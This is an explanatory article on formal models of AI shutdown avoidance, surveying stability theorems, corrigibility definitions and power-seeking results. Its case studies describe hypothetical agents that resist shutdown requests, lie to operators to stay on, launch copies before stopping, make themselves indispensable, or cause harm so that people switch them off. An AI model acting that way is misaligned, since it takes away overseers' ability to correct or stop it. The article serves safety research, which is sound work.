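# Shutdown avoidance and its stability in Markov decision process models of AI agents

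## Markov decision processes, policies and shutdown

Shutdown avoidance is behaviour that keeps an AI agent running when its operators want it off. It matters in debates about dangerous AI because an obvious reply to the concern is that somebody can switch off a system that misbehaves. That reply holds only if developers can build suitable agents. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes the design problem as building agents that stop on request, do not try to prevent the request, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Without the last condition the problem would be trivial, since an agent that does nothing meets the first two.

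Developers can test whether an agent shuts down when told to, but the environment they test it in is never quite the same as the one they deploy it in. An agent that stopped every time its testers told it to might not stop in deployment, where the inputs, odds and payoffs are slightly different. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) models each environment as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice, and examines whether shutdown in one process carries over to a second process close to the first. It proves that shutdown carries over in two cases, each under conditions, and constructs a third case in which an arbitrarily small change is enough to keep the agent from ever shutting down.

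Agents can do harm in many ways, but Gunter and colleagues give two reasons to focus on shutdown. First, an agent that cannot act has no power, so almost any agent that seeks power will avoid being shut down. Second, they expect an agent that accepts shutdown to do limited damage, because its operators would stop it once they noticed the trouble. The second argument assumes that operators notice in time, which no theorem about the agent can establish.

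### The parts of the model

A Markov decision process has five parts, which mathematicians write as $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$:

- $S$ is the set of states, the situations in which the agent can find itself.
- $A$ is the set of actions open to the agent.
- $P$ gives the transition probabilities: for each state and action, the chance of landing in each possible next state.
- $R$ gives the reward, a number that the agent collects at each step. It may depend on the state, the action and the state that follows.
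- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step it lies in the future.

The Markov assumption is that the next state and the expected reward depend only on the present state and action, so knowing more of the history would not change the probabilities (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998, *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*). The states must therefore include anything from the past that affects the future. For example, if an agent counts as safe only when it shuts down within five minutes of deployment, a possible condition that Gunter and colleagues mention, the states must record the time.

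A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In this model, the agent is its policy, so a neural network, a look-up table and a clerk with a rulebook are the same agent if they choose the same actions with the same probabilities in each state.

To compare policies, one adds up the rewards they can expect. The value of a policy $\pi$ from a starting state $s$ is

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \,\right],$$

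where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the average runs over everything that might happen when the agent starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. Discounting keeps this sum finite even though the process never ends. Kaelbling and colleagues give a second reading of the discount factor which is often easier to picture: the same sum is the plain, undiscounted reward that the agent would expect if each step carried a chance of $1-\gamma$ that the run stops there. A discount factor of 0.9 then amounts to an expected run of ten steps.

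The value of a state equals the expected reward of the next step plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the state that step leads to. Writing this down for every state gives a set of linear equations with exactly one solution, so finding the values doesn't require summing an infinite series. There is one equation per state, so a model with more states has more equations to solve.

An optimal policy attains the highest possible value from every state. Kaelbling and colleagues cite a proof by Howard that such a policy exists when future rewards are discounted over an infinite horizon, and that it can be stationary, meaning that its choice of action depends on the state and not on how many steps have passed.

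The model represents shutdown as an absorbing state, one that no action leaves. Gunter and colleagues allow a whole set of these, called safe states. The agent may move among them but can never leave the set. The modeller decides which states belong in it. They might be states in which the agent has switched itself off, handed control to humans for the rest of the run, or taken some other irreversible step. A stricter definition counts a state as safe only if the agent shut down without first launching copies or helpers elsewhere. Gunter and colleagues admit that a modeller may not be able to recognise such helpers in practice.

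### WORK and OFF

The smallest useful example has two states, WORK and OFF. In WORK the agent has two actions. "Continue" gives a reward of −0.1 and leaves the agent in WORK. "Shut down" gives a reward of 0 and leads to OFF, where every action gives a reward of 0 and leads back to OFF. The discount factor is 0.9.

An agent that continues forever receives rewards of −0.1, −0.09, −0.081 and so on, which sum to −0.1/(1 − 0.9) = −1. The other reading of the discount factor gives the same total, as ten expected steps with a reward of −0.1 each. An agent that shuts down immediately gets 0, and one that works for a single step first gets −0.1. The optimal policy is therefore to shut down immediately, but only because the reward for continuing is negative. If that reward were 0.1 instead, continuing forever would be worth 1, and the optimal policy would be never to shut down.

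Now take a policy that shuts down with probability $p$ whenever it is in WORK. Once the policy is fixed, there are no choices left in the model. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, put the general fact this way: a policy on a Markov decision process induces a Markov chain, which is a system that hops from state to state with fixed probabilities. In the example the whole chain fits in a small table of numbers, with one row for the present state and one column for the next (WORK first, then OFF):

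$$\begin{pmatrix} 1-p & p \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This chain determines whether the agent ever reaches OFF and how long that takes on average. If $p$ is above zero, the agent is certain to reach OFF, after $1/p$ steps on average. With $p = 0.5$ that is two steps, and the policy's value is about −0.09. With $p = 0.01$ it is 100 steps, and the value is about −0.91. With $p = 0$ the agent never reaches OFF, and the value is −1. The last two values differ by less than 0.1, although the agent is certain to shut down in one case and never does in the other, so a policy's value can be a poor guide to whether the agent shuts down at all.

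The example does not include an order to stop. The agent shuts down, or fails to, by its own action. To include an order, a modeller can split WORK into two states, one in which the order has come and one in which it has not, and examine what the policy does in each. Gunter and colleagues mostly leave out such orders and ask only whether the agent ends up in a safe state. Other authors define acceptance of shutdown more strictly.

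### Why this model, and how far it stretches

Markov decision processes are useful here because they apply broadly. According to Gunter and colleagues, they can describe any fixed policy on a finite, fully observable state space, however the policy works internally. A theorem proved in this model holds for a game-playing program and for a language model that takes actions, as long as someone can write down suitable states. It may also hold for architectures not yet invented.

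Real agents and environments may not fit this model. An agent may learn as it acts, so that its policy does not stay fixed. The environment may be continuous, and agents seldom observe everything that matters. Continuous space and time can be handled crudely, by dividing them into pieces small enough that the difference no longer matters. Learning and partial observation can be handled by enlarging the state.

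Learning can make an agent act differently in what the model treats as one state. For example, an agent might work on its first turn and shut down on its second. No stationary policy on the states WORK and OFF produces this behavior, because the agent takes different actions in WORK. Adding one bit of memory, which records whether the agent has already worked, splits WORK into two states. The agent continues in the first and shuts down in the second, so its policy is stationary again.

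This construction works for any amount of memory, including the weights of a neural network that keeps training during deployment. Each state of the environment splits into one copy for every possible setting of the weights, and each transition leads to the copy with the weights the learning rule would produce. A 16-bit weight can take 65,536 values, so $n$ such weights multiply the number of states by $65{,}536^n$. (Gunter and colleagues mistakenly print $16^n$.) The two-state example grows to 131,072 states with one adjustable weight and to more than eight billion with two. Present-day networks have billions of weights.

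Partial observation poses a particular problem for the study of shutdown avoidance, because an agent that sees the full state of the world can also see whether it is in a test. A fixed policy could then stop in every test state and in no other. Gunter and colleagues grant that no safety guarantee is possible if the agent knows for certain which setting it is in. We therefore want to model agents that are unsure which setting they are in.

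The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent receives an observation that depends on the state and must infer what it cannot observe. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate it with a corridor of four cells, the third of which is the goal. The agent recognises the goal cell when it is there but cannot tell the other cells apart. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction with probability 0.1, and the agent stays where it is if a wall blocks the move. At the start, it assigns a probability of one third to each of the three ordinary cells. If it moves east and does not find the goal, the rules of probability give updated beliefs of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 for the first, second and fourth cells. After another move east without finding the goal, these become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so the agent can be fairly confident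 that it is in the fourth cell, at the eastern end.

Such a belief summarizes everything in the agent's history that bears on its current state. It can therefore serve as a state in a new process, the "belief MDP", whose states are the possible beliefs. The reward for a belief is the average of the rewards in the underlying states, weighted by the probability the agent assigns to each. Kaelbling and colleagues explain why an agent cannot earn reward just by believing pleasant things. Its beliefs come from a correct model of the world and of the observations, so the weighted average is the reward it should expect.

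However, beliefs form a continuum even when the world has only two states. Gunter and colleagues propose rounding them, for instance by giving the agent finite memory to store them in. If every probability is a multiple of 0.01, there are 101 possible beliefs about two states, 176,851 about four, and over four trillion about ten. Rounding also makes the new process only an approximation of the old one.

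So far the agent has been unsure only about which state it is in. It might also not know which states exist, or how likely one is to follow another. Gunter and colleagues model this, too, as uncertainty about which state the agent is in. For example, if the agent is unsure whether the probability of passing from one state to another is 0.5 or 0.6, the modeller makes two copies of the whole process, one with each probability, and treats the agent as unsure which copy it is in.

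Suppose, for example, that the "shut down" action sometimes fails, and that it works with probability either 0.5 or 0.6. The model now needs two copies of the WORK and OFF states, one for each possible probability. An agent that starts with even odds, tries to shut down and finds itself still in WORK should raise its probability for the less reliable switch from 0.50 to 0.56, and after a second failure to 0.61. One uncertain number with two possible values requires only two copies, but ten uncertain numbers with ten possible values each require ten billion. The real environment must also be among these copies, or the agent can never learn the truth, however long it observes.

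Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe a version that doesn't need a list of candidates. In the "Bayes-adaptive" process, each state includes a tally of the transitions the agent has seen, which determines the agent's current estimate of every probability. Because the tally can grow in many ways, they count $|S|^t$ reachable states at a horizon of $t$ steps for a process with $|S|$ states, which for ten states and twenty steps comes to $10^{20}$. The best policy for an agent that must learn the probabilities will also generally earn less reward than the best policy for an agent that already knows them, because the learner may have to use some actions to find them out.

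That last point matters for one of the two cases in which Gunter and colleagues prove stability, where the agent's reward is close to the best possible. They measure closeness by the reward the agent actually collects in the environment, whatever it believes, so their proof does not require the agent to see everything. But it is harder for an agent that is ignorant of its surroundings to get close to the best possible reward, and harder for its developers to show that it does.

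Gunter and colleagues call the number of states extravagant, but they describe ways in which the problem is less severe. Many combinations of memory and belief can never occur, because no possible history leads to them. Copies of the world that the evidence soon rules out stop making much difference. A coarse model is also sometimes enough. For example, one can study negotiation through the board game Diplomacy without modelling individual atoms. They accept, however, that proving an agent is near-optimal will be extraordinarily difficult in all but the most constrained settings.

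Their other case concerns one known policy, such as a given language model, and the prospects are better. Developers can run the agent many times in a sandbox and count how often it shuts down, without listing the states. This gives only an estimate. Even if a thousand runs all end in shutdown, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

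### Earlier work

The formal study of shutdown began with Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), who in *Corrigibility* used a model with three time steps instead of a Markov decision process: the agent acts, the programmers press a button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. They looked for a utility function, a scoring of outcomes, that would make the agent stop when the button is pressed without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the pressing, but found none that met all their demands. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned to Markov decision processes. They proved that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Training does not pick an agent's goals at random from all possible rewards, however, so Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable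 and predictive for trained agents*, considered only goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training. They concluded that the agent would probably avoid shutdown in a state it had never visited. This conclusion assumes that all those goals are equally likely, which Thorstad disputes, and that the agent can reach none of its training states from the new one. Gunter and colleagues, including Krakovna, instead take an agent that does shut down, for whatever reason, and ask how much its environment can change before it no longer does so.

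## What counts as accepting or avoiding shutdown

Gunter and colleagues start from an agent that shuts down, and they use three definitions of shutting down. All three depend only on whether and when the agent reaches a shutdown state, not on what it does on the way. Other authors use stricter definitions, which are harder to check. The stability theorems prove that the agent still shuts down after a small change in the environment, but only under the definition of shutdown used in each proof.

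### Reaching a shutdown state

The first definition applies to a single policy, which Gunter and colleagues call "bounded time safe" if, from every starting state, it reaches a shutdown state with probability 1 after a finite number of steps. The name is a little misleading, because there may be no fixed limit on how many steps a run can take. In the WORK and OFF example, a policy that continues with probability 0.99 at each step is certain to stop eventually, but it has a 37 per cent chance of still working after 100 steps and some chance of still working after any given number of steps.

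The second definition concerns an environment together with all the policies that do well in it. A policy $\pi$ is near-optimal with margin $\varepsilon$ if

$$V^{\pi}(s) > V^{*}(s) - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every state } s,$$

where $V^{*}(s)$ is the highest value that any policy attains from $s$. An environment is $(N, \varepsilon)$-safe if every such policy has a time to shutdown of at most $N$ steps, whatever state it starts in. The important word is "every". Developers may not know which near-optimal policy their training will produce, but if the environment is $(N, \varepsilon)$-safe they don't need to know. The environment can pass only if staying on is costly enough to push every policy that does it for long outside the margin.

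In WORK and OFF one can work out exactly when that happens. Take a policy that continues with probability $q$ whenever it is in WORK. With probability $q$ it collects −0.1 and faces the same situation one step later, so its value satisfies $V = q(-0.1 + 0.9V)$, which gives

$$V = \frac{-0.1\,q}{1 - 0.9\,q}.$$

The best possible value is 0, which the agent gets by shutting down at once. With a margin of $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a policy is near-optimal if its value is above −0.5, which requires $q$ to be below 10/11. The time to shutdown, $1/(1-q)$, is then under 11 steps, so the environment is (11, 0.5)-safe.

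The bound depends heavily on the margin $\varepsilon$. The time to shutdown is at most just over 2 steps with a margin of 0.1, 91 steps with a margin of 0.9, and 991 steps with a margin of 0.99. At $\varepsilon = 1$, every policy with $q$ below 1 is near-optimal. Each of these policies is still certain to stop, but no single $N$ works for all of them because some take longer than any given $N$. When $\varepsilon$ is above 1, even the policy that never stops is near-optimal. Developers who want to use this definition therefore need a good estimate of how far their agent falls short of the best possible reward.

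Gunter and colleagues also give a formula for the time to shutdown, which adds up the probability that the agent is still running after $k$ steps, for every $k$. Their sum starts at $k = 1$, which gives 10 for $q = 10/11$. It should start at $k = 0$, which gives 11. This error lowers every time to shutdown by exactly one step, so it cancels out when one compares two environments. The time to shutdown is an average, and a policy at the edge of the 0.5 margin has a 35 per cent chance of still running after 11 steps.

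The third definition, the shutdown probability, returns to a single policy. It is the probability that the agent ever reaches a shutdown state, given a fixed policy and distribution of starting states. It doesn't depend on rewards, so it can be applied without knowing what the agent is trying to achieve or how well it does. Gunter and colleagues also no longer require certainty. A language model gives some tiny probability to almost any output, so nearly every language model would fail a definition that required probability 1, however rarely it misbehaved.

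With only WORK and OFF, the shutdown probability is 1 for every $q$ below 1 and 0 for $q = 1$. It can be between 0 and 1 only if the agent has somewhere else to get stuck. Suppose we add a third state, ESCAPED, which the agent also cannot leave. At each step in WORK, the agent stays with probability 0.90, shuts down with probability 0.09 and escapes with probability 0.01. It will eventually leave WORK, and when it does, it goes to OFF with probability $0.09/(0.09 + 0.01) = 0.9$, so its shutdown probability is 0.9.

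A policy can shut down in an unsafe environment or avoid shutdown in a safe one. If continuing earns 0.1 instead of −0.1, the optimal policy never shuts down, so the environment is not $(N, \varepsilon)$-safe for any $N$ or $\varepsilon$. An agent that shuts down with probability 0.5 at each step still has a shutdown probability of 1 in that environment. Conversely, an agent that always continues has a shutdown probability of 0 in the original environment, which is (11, 0.5)-safe. The safety property does not apply to that agent because it earns too little to be near-optimal.

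### The choice made in one state

Much of the earlier work defines avoidance by what the agent does at a single moment. Krakovna and Kramar consider a state the agent never visited in training, where one action leads to a terminal state with certainty. The agent avoids shutdown if it takes any other action.

Turner and colleagues classify actions instead of agents. They ask how likely an action is to be optimal in a given state for a randomly drawn reward function, and how power-seeking the action is. The power of a state is the average, over reward functions, of the best value the agent can obtain from the next step onwards, rescaled to a reward per step. One action is more power-seeking than another if it leads, on average, to states with more power.

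To illustrate both measures, suppose WORK and OFF each have an independent random reward between 0 and 1. From OFF the agent can only stay, so its reward averages 1/2. From WORK it can choose the state with the larger reward, which averages 2/3. Continuing is therefore more power-seeking than shutting down, although shutting down is optimal for half of the reward functions.

According to *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), an optimal agent resists immediate shutdown if, given its beliefs and measured by its own reward, continuing is worth strictly more than switching off. In the original WORK and OFF example, switching off is worth 0, while continuing for one step and then acting optimally is worth −0.1, so the agent does not resist. If continuing earns a reward of 0.1 instead, it is worth 1 and switching off is still worth 0, so the agent resists.

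Such definitions are easy to apply because they only require comparing the actions available in one state. But they treat delaying shutdown by one step the same as refusing ever to shut down. They also leave out what the agent did before it reached that state.

### Responding to a request

Soares and colleagues call an agent "corrigible" if it accepts correction from outside, and they list four things that this includes at least:

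- The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- If a safety device such as a shutdown button breaks, the agent is inclined to mend it, or failing that to tell the programmers.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. It creates other agents only if they are corrigible too.

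In their formal model, Soares and colleagues also require that the agent have no incentive to get its own shutdown button pressed. Suppose that an ordinary action is worth 10 to the agent if nobody presses the button, and leads to a press 10 per cent of the time. An alarming action is worth only 9 if nobody presses, but leads to a press 90 per cent of the time. If shutting down after a press is worth 11, the ordinary action has an expected value of 10.1 and the alarming one 10.8, so the agent prefers the alarming action. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent might deliberately do harm to make its programmers press the button.

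In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) calls an agent shutdownable and useful if it shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Unlike Soares and colleagues, he does not require the agent to let people modify it, to repair the button, or to keep these properties as it builds other agents.

Thornley studies interference using a state with three actions. The agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press (making one less likely), or try to cause a press (making one more likely). An agent is "shutdown-averse" in that state if it would reliably choose to prevent, and "shutdown-seeking" if it would reliably choose to cause. Thornley assumes that the agent shuts down immediately once someone presses the button, so these labels cover interference with the request, not disobedience. An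 agent that chose at random between preventing and leaving alone would get neither label, though its operators might reasonably want one for it.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets similar requirements in a model where the agent can set a shutdown variable directly, through an action called BLOCK or one called CAUSE. When the agent is instructed to shut down, BLOCK must always be dominated, meaning that the agent has a better option. This requirement constrains the agent's preferences as well as its behaviour.

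Thorstad changes Thornley's list in two ways that affect the verdicts below. He requires obedience only in stated circumstances, which in his own argument are those where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He also drops the ban on causing requests, because an agent about to cause a catastrophe might do well to encourage people to stop it.

The most detailed definition comes from Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*. In their model the agent makes a first decision, which may influence the human. The human then requests shutdown or does not. The agent makes a second decision, and as a result it either shuts down or keeps running. Write $H = 0$ for a request, $S = 0$ for shutdown and $U$ for the human's utility, with 0 as a neutral level. An agent is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

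- **Obedience:** $P(S = 0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H = 0)) = 1$, so that a request always leads to shutdown.
- **Vigilance:** the agent ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever, given the information the human has, shutting down has a higher expected utility than letting the agent go on.
- **Caution:** $\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$, so that shutting the agent down is not harmful on average.

The "do" in the obedience condition means supposing that someone intervenes to make the request, regardless of what would otherwise have happened. Without the "do", an agent could count as obedient by preventing any request from being made. Carey and Everitt call this laxer version weak shutdown instructability.

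The caution condition rules out another way of avoiding shutdown, in which an agent makes itself indispensable. Suppose an agent has taken over an electricity network, and the public loses 5 units of utility if it keeps running and 10 if it is switched off. A vigilant human has no reason to ask for shutdown, so the agent can be obedient and still avoid it. The agent fails the caution condition because shutting it down has a utility of −10.

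Carey and Everitt prove that every shutdown instructable agent has non-negative expected utility for the human. They call an agent "shutdown aligned" if it shuts down whenever it ought to, with or without a request. Such an agent can be disobedient. Their example is a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks, but still stops exactly when it should given the user's real values. If those values changed so that the user wanted only to be obeyed, the chatbot's expected utility would be −1, compared with 0 if it were switched off. For this reason, Carey and Everitt think obedience and vigilance protect human control better than an agent's good judgement does.

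They argue that their definition is easier to test than one based on what the agent attempts or intends, because it refers only to behaviour and its consequences. This is true of obedience, but vigilance and caution depend on the human's true utility function, as they acknowledge, and a developer who could write that down would have much less need of an off switch. Vigilance depends on the human as well as the agent. Someone who always asks for shutdown is vigilant with any agent, but an agent may fail to meet the definition because its human is careless.

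### Five cases

The table shows these definitions applied to the same five agents. The criterion in the second column is a shutdown probability of 1, and the criterion in the third is whether the agent chooses the shutdown action in the one state under study.

| Agent | Reaches shutdown | Shuts down in one state | Corrigible | Shutdownable and useful | Shutdown instructable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
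| Resists a request and stops later | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Talks the human out of a request and stops later | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails | Can pass if going on is better for the human |
| Starts a copy of itself, then stops | Passes | Passes | Fails | Unclear | Fails |
| Shuts itself down at once, unasked | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes if stopping does no harm |
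| Ignores all requests, but the environment switches it off with chance 1/N per step | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Definitions that depend on reaching a shutdown state fail most plainly when an agent resists shutdown and stops late, as Gunter and colleagues themselves point out. An agent that spends a week fighting off its operators and then switches off has a shutdown probability of 1. Their bound on the time to shutdown helps somewhat, since it limits the average delay to $N$ steps, but an agent may do a great deal of damage in $N$ steps. Carey and Everitt treat each step as a separate shutdown problem, so ignoring a request even once counts as disobedience. The resisting agent also fails the one-state definitions, but so does an agent that takes one more step to save its work.

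A modeller can fix the shutdown probability measure by adding a deadline, so that being off counts as shutdown only if the agent stopped in time. With a deadline of five steps, the shutdown probability of the policy that continues with probability 10/11 falls from 1 to 0.38. The time limit should run from the shutdown request. Gunter and colleagues give the example of five minutes from deployment, but a perfectly obedient agent would fail that test if nobody had asked it to stop.

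Persuasion is a harder case to fix. Suppose an operator is about to switch an agent off, and the agent falsely says it has fixed the fault. The operator drops the plan, and the agent finishes its job and stops. The lie breaks Soares and colleagues' ban on manipulation and Thornley's ban on preventing shutdown requests. Under Carey and Everitt's definition, the verdict depends on whether switching the agent off would have been better for the operator. If so, the lie has undermined vigilance and the agent fails. If letting it continue was better, the agent can pass. Carey and Everitt accept this consequence, and give the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. Whether that verdict is wrong depends on whether one objects to manipulation itself or only to its results.

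To rule that being off does not count as shutdown when the agent got there after a lie, the modeller needs a theory of the operator. The state can record what the agent said and what the operator did, but not what the operator would have done on hearing the truth, because that is not part of the history. Somebody must also be able to recognise the lie. The one-state definitions don't help, because an honest agent that keeps working when nobody has asked it to stop also fails them.

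An agent that starts a copy on another server and then stops counts as accepting shutdown under both kinds of definition that rely on states alone, because it reached OFF and chose the shutdown action when the time came. Soares and colleagues exclude it with their rule about creating other agents. Carey and Everitt exclude it by counting an agent as shut down only when all its subagents are too. Thornley's conditions are less clear, because the agent stopped when someone pressed the button and did not interfere with the pressing. But he mentions copying to new servers as a way of resisting shutdown, so he presumably means "shut down" to cover copies. Gunter and colleagues' stricter choice of shutdown states, which leaves out those with a copy still running, also correctly excludes the agent, as long as somebody can detect the copy.

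The self-terminating agent raises the opposite problem, because it accepts shutdown so readily that it is useless. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises its expected reward. The paper defines death as the end of all observations and actions, and proves that for such an agent death is equivalent to an absorbing state with a reward of 0. If the other rewards are never negative and some available action has a positive value, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death. If the other rewards are all negative, it takes an action that leads to certain death as soon as it can.

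Adding the same amount to every reward normally doesn't change which policy is best. In WORK and OFF, for example, adding 0.2 to the rewards in both states makes continuing forever worth 1 and shutting down worth 2, so the agent still shuts down. But if death always has a reward of 0, only the reward for continuing rises, from −0.1 to 0.1, and the agent continues forever instead of shutting down.

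Martin and colleagues suggest that self-termination might serve as a tripwire, because an agent that became capable enough would destroy itself instead of improving itself further. They add that such an agent would itself be a safety risk. If it cannot switch itself off, it has an incentive to behave so badly that people do it, which is the incentive that worries Soares and colleagues. An agent that behaves this way may still have a shutdown probability of 1. Carey and Everitt's caution condition can exclude it, because the harm it does before shutdown lowers the human's utility even if the agent ends up off. Thornley's ban on causing shutdown requests excludes it directly, but would also exclude an agent that reported its own dangerous fault in order to be switched off, which is a point in favour of Thorstad's version.

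Only an explicit requirement for competence excludes the agent that harmlessly stops at once. Gunter and colleagues regard this agent as fairly safe but not very useful, and say that their framework also covers agents that work for a while first. A modeller who wants to exclude it can count OFF as shutdown only after the agent has finished its task or received a request. Either event is easy to record in the state.

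Gunter and colleagues devised the last case to challenge their own definition. They change every transition in an arbitrary environment so that, whatever the agent does, it has a $1/N$ chance of landing in a shutdown state. The expected time to shutdown is then at most $N$ for every policy, including one that would do anything to stay on. With $N = 1{,}000$ and a reward of 0.1 for continuing, an agent that never chooses to stop has a shutdown probability of 1, and its value falls only from 1 to 0.991. The environment is therefore (1,000, $\varepsilon$)-safe for every margin $\varepsilon$. Gunter and colleagues say that hardly anybody would accept a small chance of shutdown at every step as a solution to AI safety.

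The verdict is wrong because the environment stopped the agent. Thornley's conditions and Carey and Everitt's obedience condition avoid this mistake by requiring shutdown in response to a request. Gunter and colleagues could avoid it by counting only shutdowns that the agent chose. The agent that never chooses to stop would then have a shutdown probability of 0. An agent that shuts down with probability 1/11 at each step would still have a shutdown probability of 0.99, because the environment would rarely stop it first.

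All these repairs reclassify some states in which the agent is off as non-shutdown states. This works for the shutdown probability, but it makes $(N, \varepsilon)$-safety impossible. Once the agent has stopped too late, or left behind a copy that nobody can stop, it can never reach a shutdown state. Starting the agent in a different state doesn't help, because a near-optimal policy can still take the bad action with a tiny probability, and any chance of never reaching a shutdown state makes the expected time to reach one infinite.

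A heavy penalty does not change this. Suppose that escaping from WORK carries a reward of −100. Any policy within 0.5 of the best value then escapes with a probability of at most 0.5 per cent. Many developers might accept that risk, but the average time to shutdown is still infinite for every policy that escapes at all. A better definition for such cases would require every near-optimal policy to reach a shutdown state with a probability of, say, at least 99.5 per cent. Gunter and colleagues concede that requiring certainty may be too strong, but their proof for near-optimal policies uses expected times and does not cover this weaker requirement.

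## Why agents may avoid shutdown in a new environment

An agent that shut down reliably throughout training may later reach a state that its training never covered. Several theorems suggest that it will probably avoid shutdown there, because more of the goals it might have favour staying on than switching off. The theorems are based on counting possible goals, so they predict an agent's behaviour only to the extent that the count matches the goals that training actually produces.

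### Counting options

Turner and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a graph of eight states. From START, the agent can shut down, which puts it in OFF permanently, or it can enter one of two rooms. Each room has an entrance hall, and the agent can't go back to START. The left room has two further states, L1 and L2. The agent can stay in L1 indefinitely, but from L2 it must return to L1. The right room has R1 and R2, and the agent can stay in either.

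In this theory, an option is a list of how often the agent visits each state under some policy, with later visits discounted just as later rewards are. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent in L1 has two options. It can stay, which gives ten discounted visits to L1, or it can alternate between L1 and L2, which gives 5.26 discounted visits to L1 and 4.74 to L2. An agent in R1 has the same two options with R1 and R2 in place of L1 and L2, and it can also move to R2 and stay there. An agent in OFF has only one option, which is ten discounted visits to OFF.

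State A "contains a copy" of state B's options if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every option of B into an option of A. R1 contains a copy of L1's options because swapping L1 with R1 and L2 with R2 turns each of L1's options into one of R1's. L1 does not contain a copy of R1's options because L1 has only two options and R1 has three.

Since there are infinitely many reward functions, the phrase "most reward functions" needs a definition. Turner and colleagues take a reward function and rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way. They say that going right is optimal for most reward functions, compared with going left, if at least as many of these arrangements favour going right as going left for every starting reward function.

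The proof pairs each arrangement of rewards that favours going left with one that favours going right. If an arrangement makes going left strictly better, swapping the rewards of the two rooms, state by state, gives the right room everything the left room offered, so going right becomes strictly better. Different arrangements remain different after the swap, so no two arrangements that favour left share a partner. Therefore, at least as many arrangements favour right as favour left, for any discount factor.

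Shutdown does badly in such counts because OFF has only one option. Here the proof covers agents that maximise their long-run average reward, the limit as the discount factor approaches 1. Rewards collected on the way don't affect such an agent's choice, which depends only on the rewards where it ends up. Suppose that OFF, L1, L2, R1 and R2 have rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in some order. Of the 120 possible orders, going right is the only best choice in 56, going left in 30 and shutting down in 28, with ties in the other six. Shutting down wins outright only if OFF has the highest reward, or if OFF has the second highest and the highest is at L2, where the agent cannot stay.

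The more states the agent can stay in, the smaller the share of reward arrangements in which shutting down is optimal. If all the rewards are different, that share is half when the agent can stay only in WORK or OFF. It would fall to one in ten if the agent could stay in OFF or any of nine other states.

The restriction to average reward also matters. Suppose one of the eight states has a reward of −100 and the other seven have a reward of 1, with a discount factor of 0.9. Going left is worse than shutting down if the −100 is in the left entrance hall or in L1, and better only if it is in OFF. Shutting down is therefore better in two cases and worse in one, because an agent that stays on passes through more states and has more chances to reach a bad one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) overstates the theorem by ranking left above shutdown at every discount factor.

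### Which environments qualify

An action that gives up options can still be optimal under most reward functions. On a one-way street with five parking places, the last of which is OFF, a car can stay where it is or drive on to the next place, but it can never go back. If the places all have different rewards and only the long-run average counts, each place is the best one in a fifth of the possible arrangements of the rewards. Driving on from the first place is therefore optimal in four-fifths of them, even though the car can't return to that place and moves closer to OFF.

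Turner replies that the theorem compares two actions only if they lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes. In the street example they do not, because a car that stays for now can still reach every place it could reach by driving on. The theorem does apply to where the car ends up, which is OFF in only one arrangement in five. This weaker conclusion is the one that matters for shutdown, because an agent cannot leave OFF, so one that ends up anywhere else has never entered it.

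Turner and colleagues give a similar example in an appendix. One action leads to a state from which the agent can reach three final outcomes, and another leads more directly to two of those three. The first action gives the agent more power, but it is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

Randomness is a harder problem for the theorem. Turner and colleagues apply it to the video game Pac-Man, where running into a ghost leads to a game-over screen that never changes, while moving away leaves thousands of long-run outcomes open. But if a ghost moves at random, a living player can't be sure of remaining in any single state, so no relabelling can turn one of the player's options into a copy of the game-over screen. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make their conditions hard to meet. Where the conditions fail, the theorem does not apply, though avoiding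 the ghost may still be optimal for most goals.

The theorem also assumes that the agent acts optimally, which trained agents rarely do. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends it to a wide range of "retargetable" decision procedures, roughly those that can be redirected towards a different outcome by changing their parameters. It also proves that the share of parameter settings that lead the agent to seek power grows with the amount of power at stake.

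### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar count only the goals for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal, which they call the training-compatible goal set. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far end, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" are compatible with that training. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

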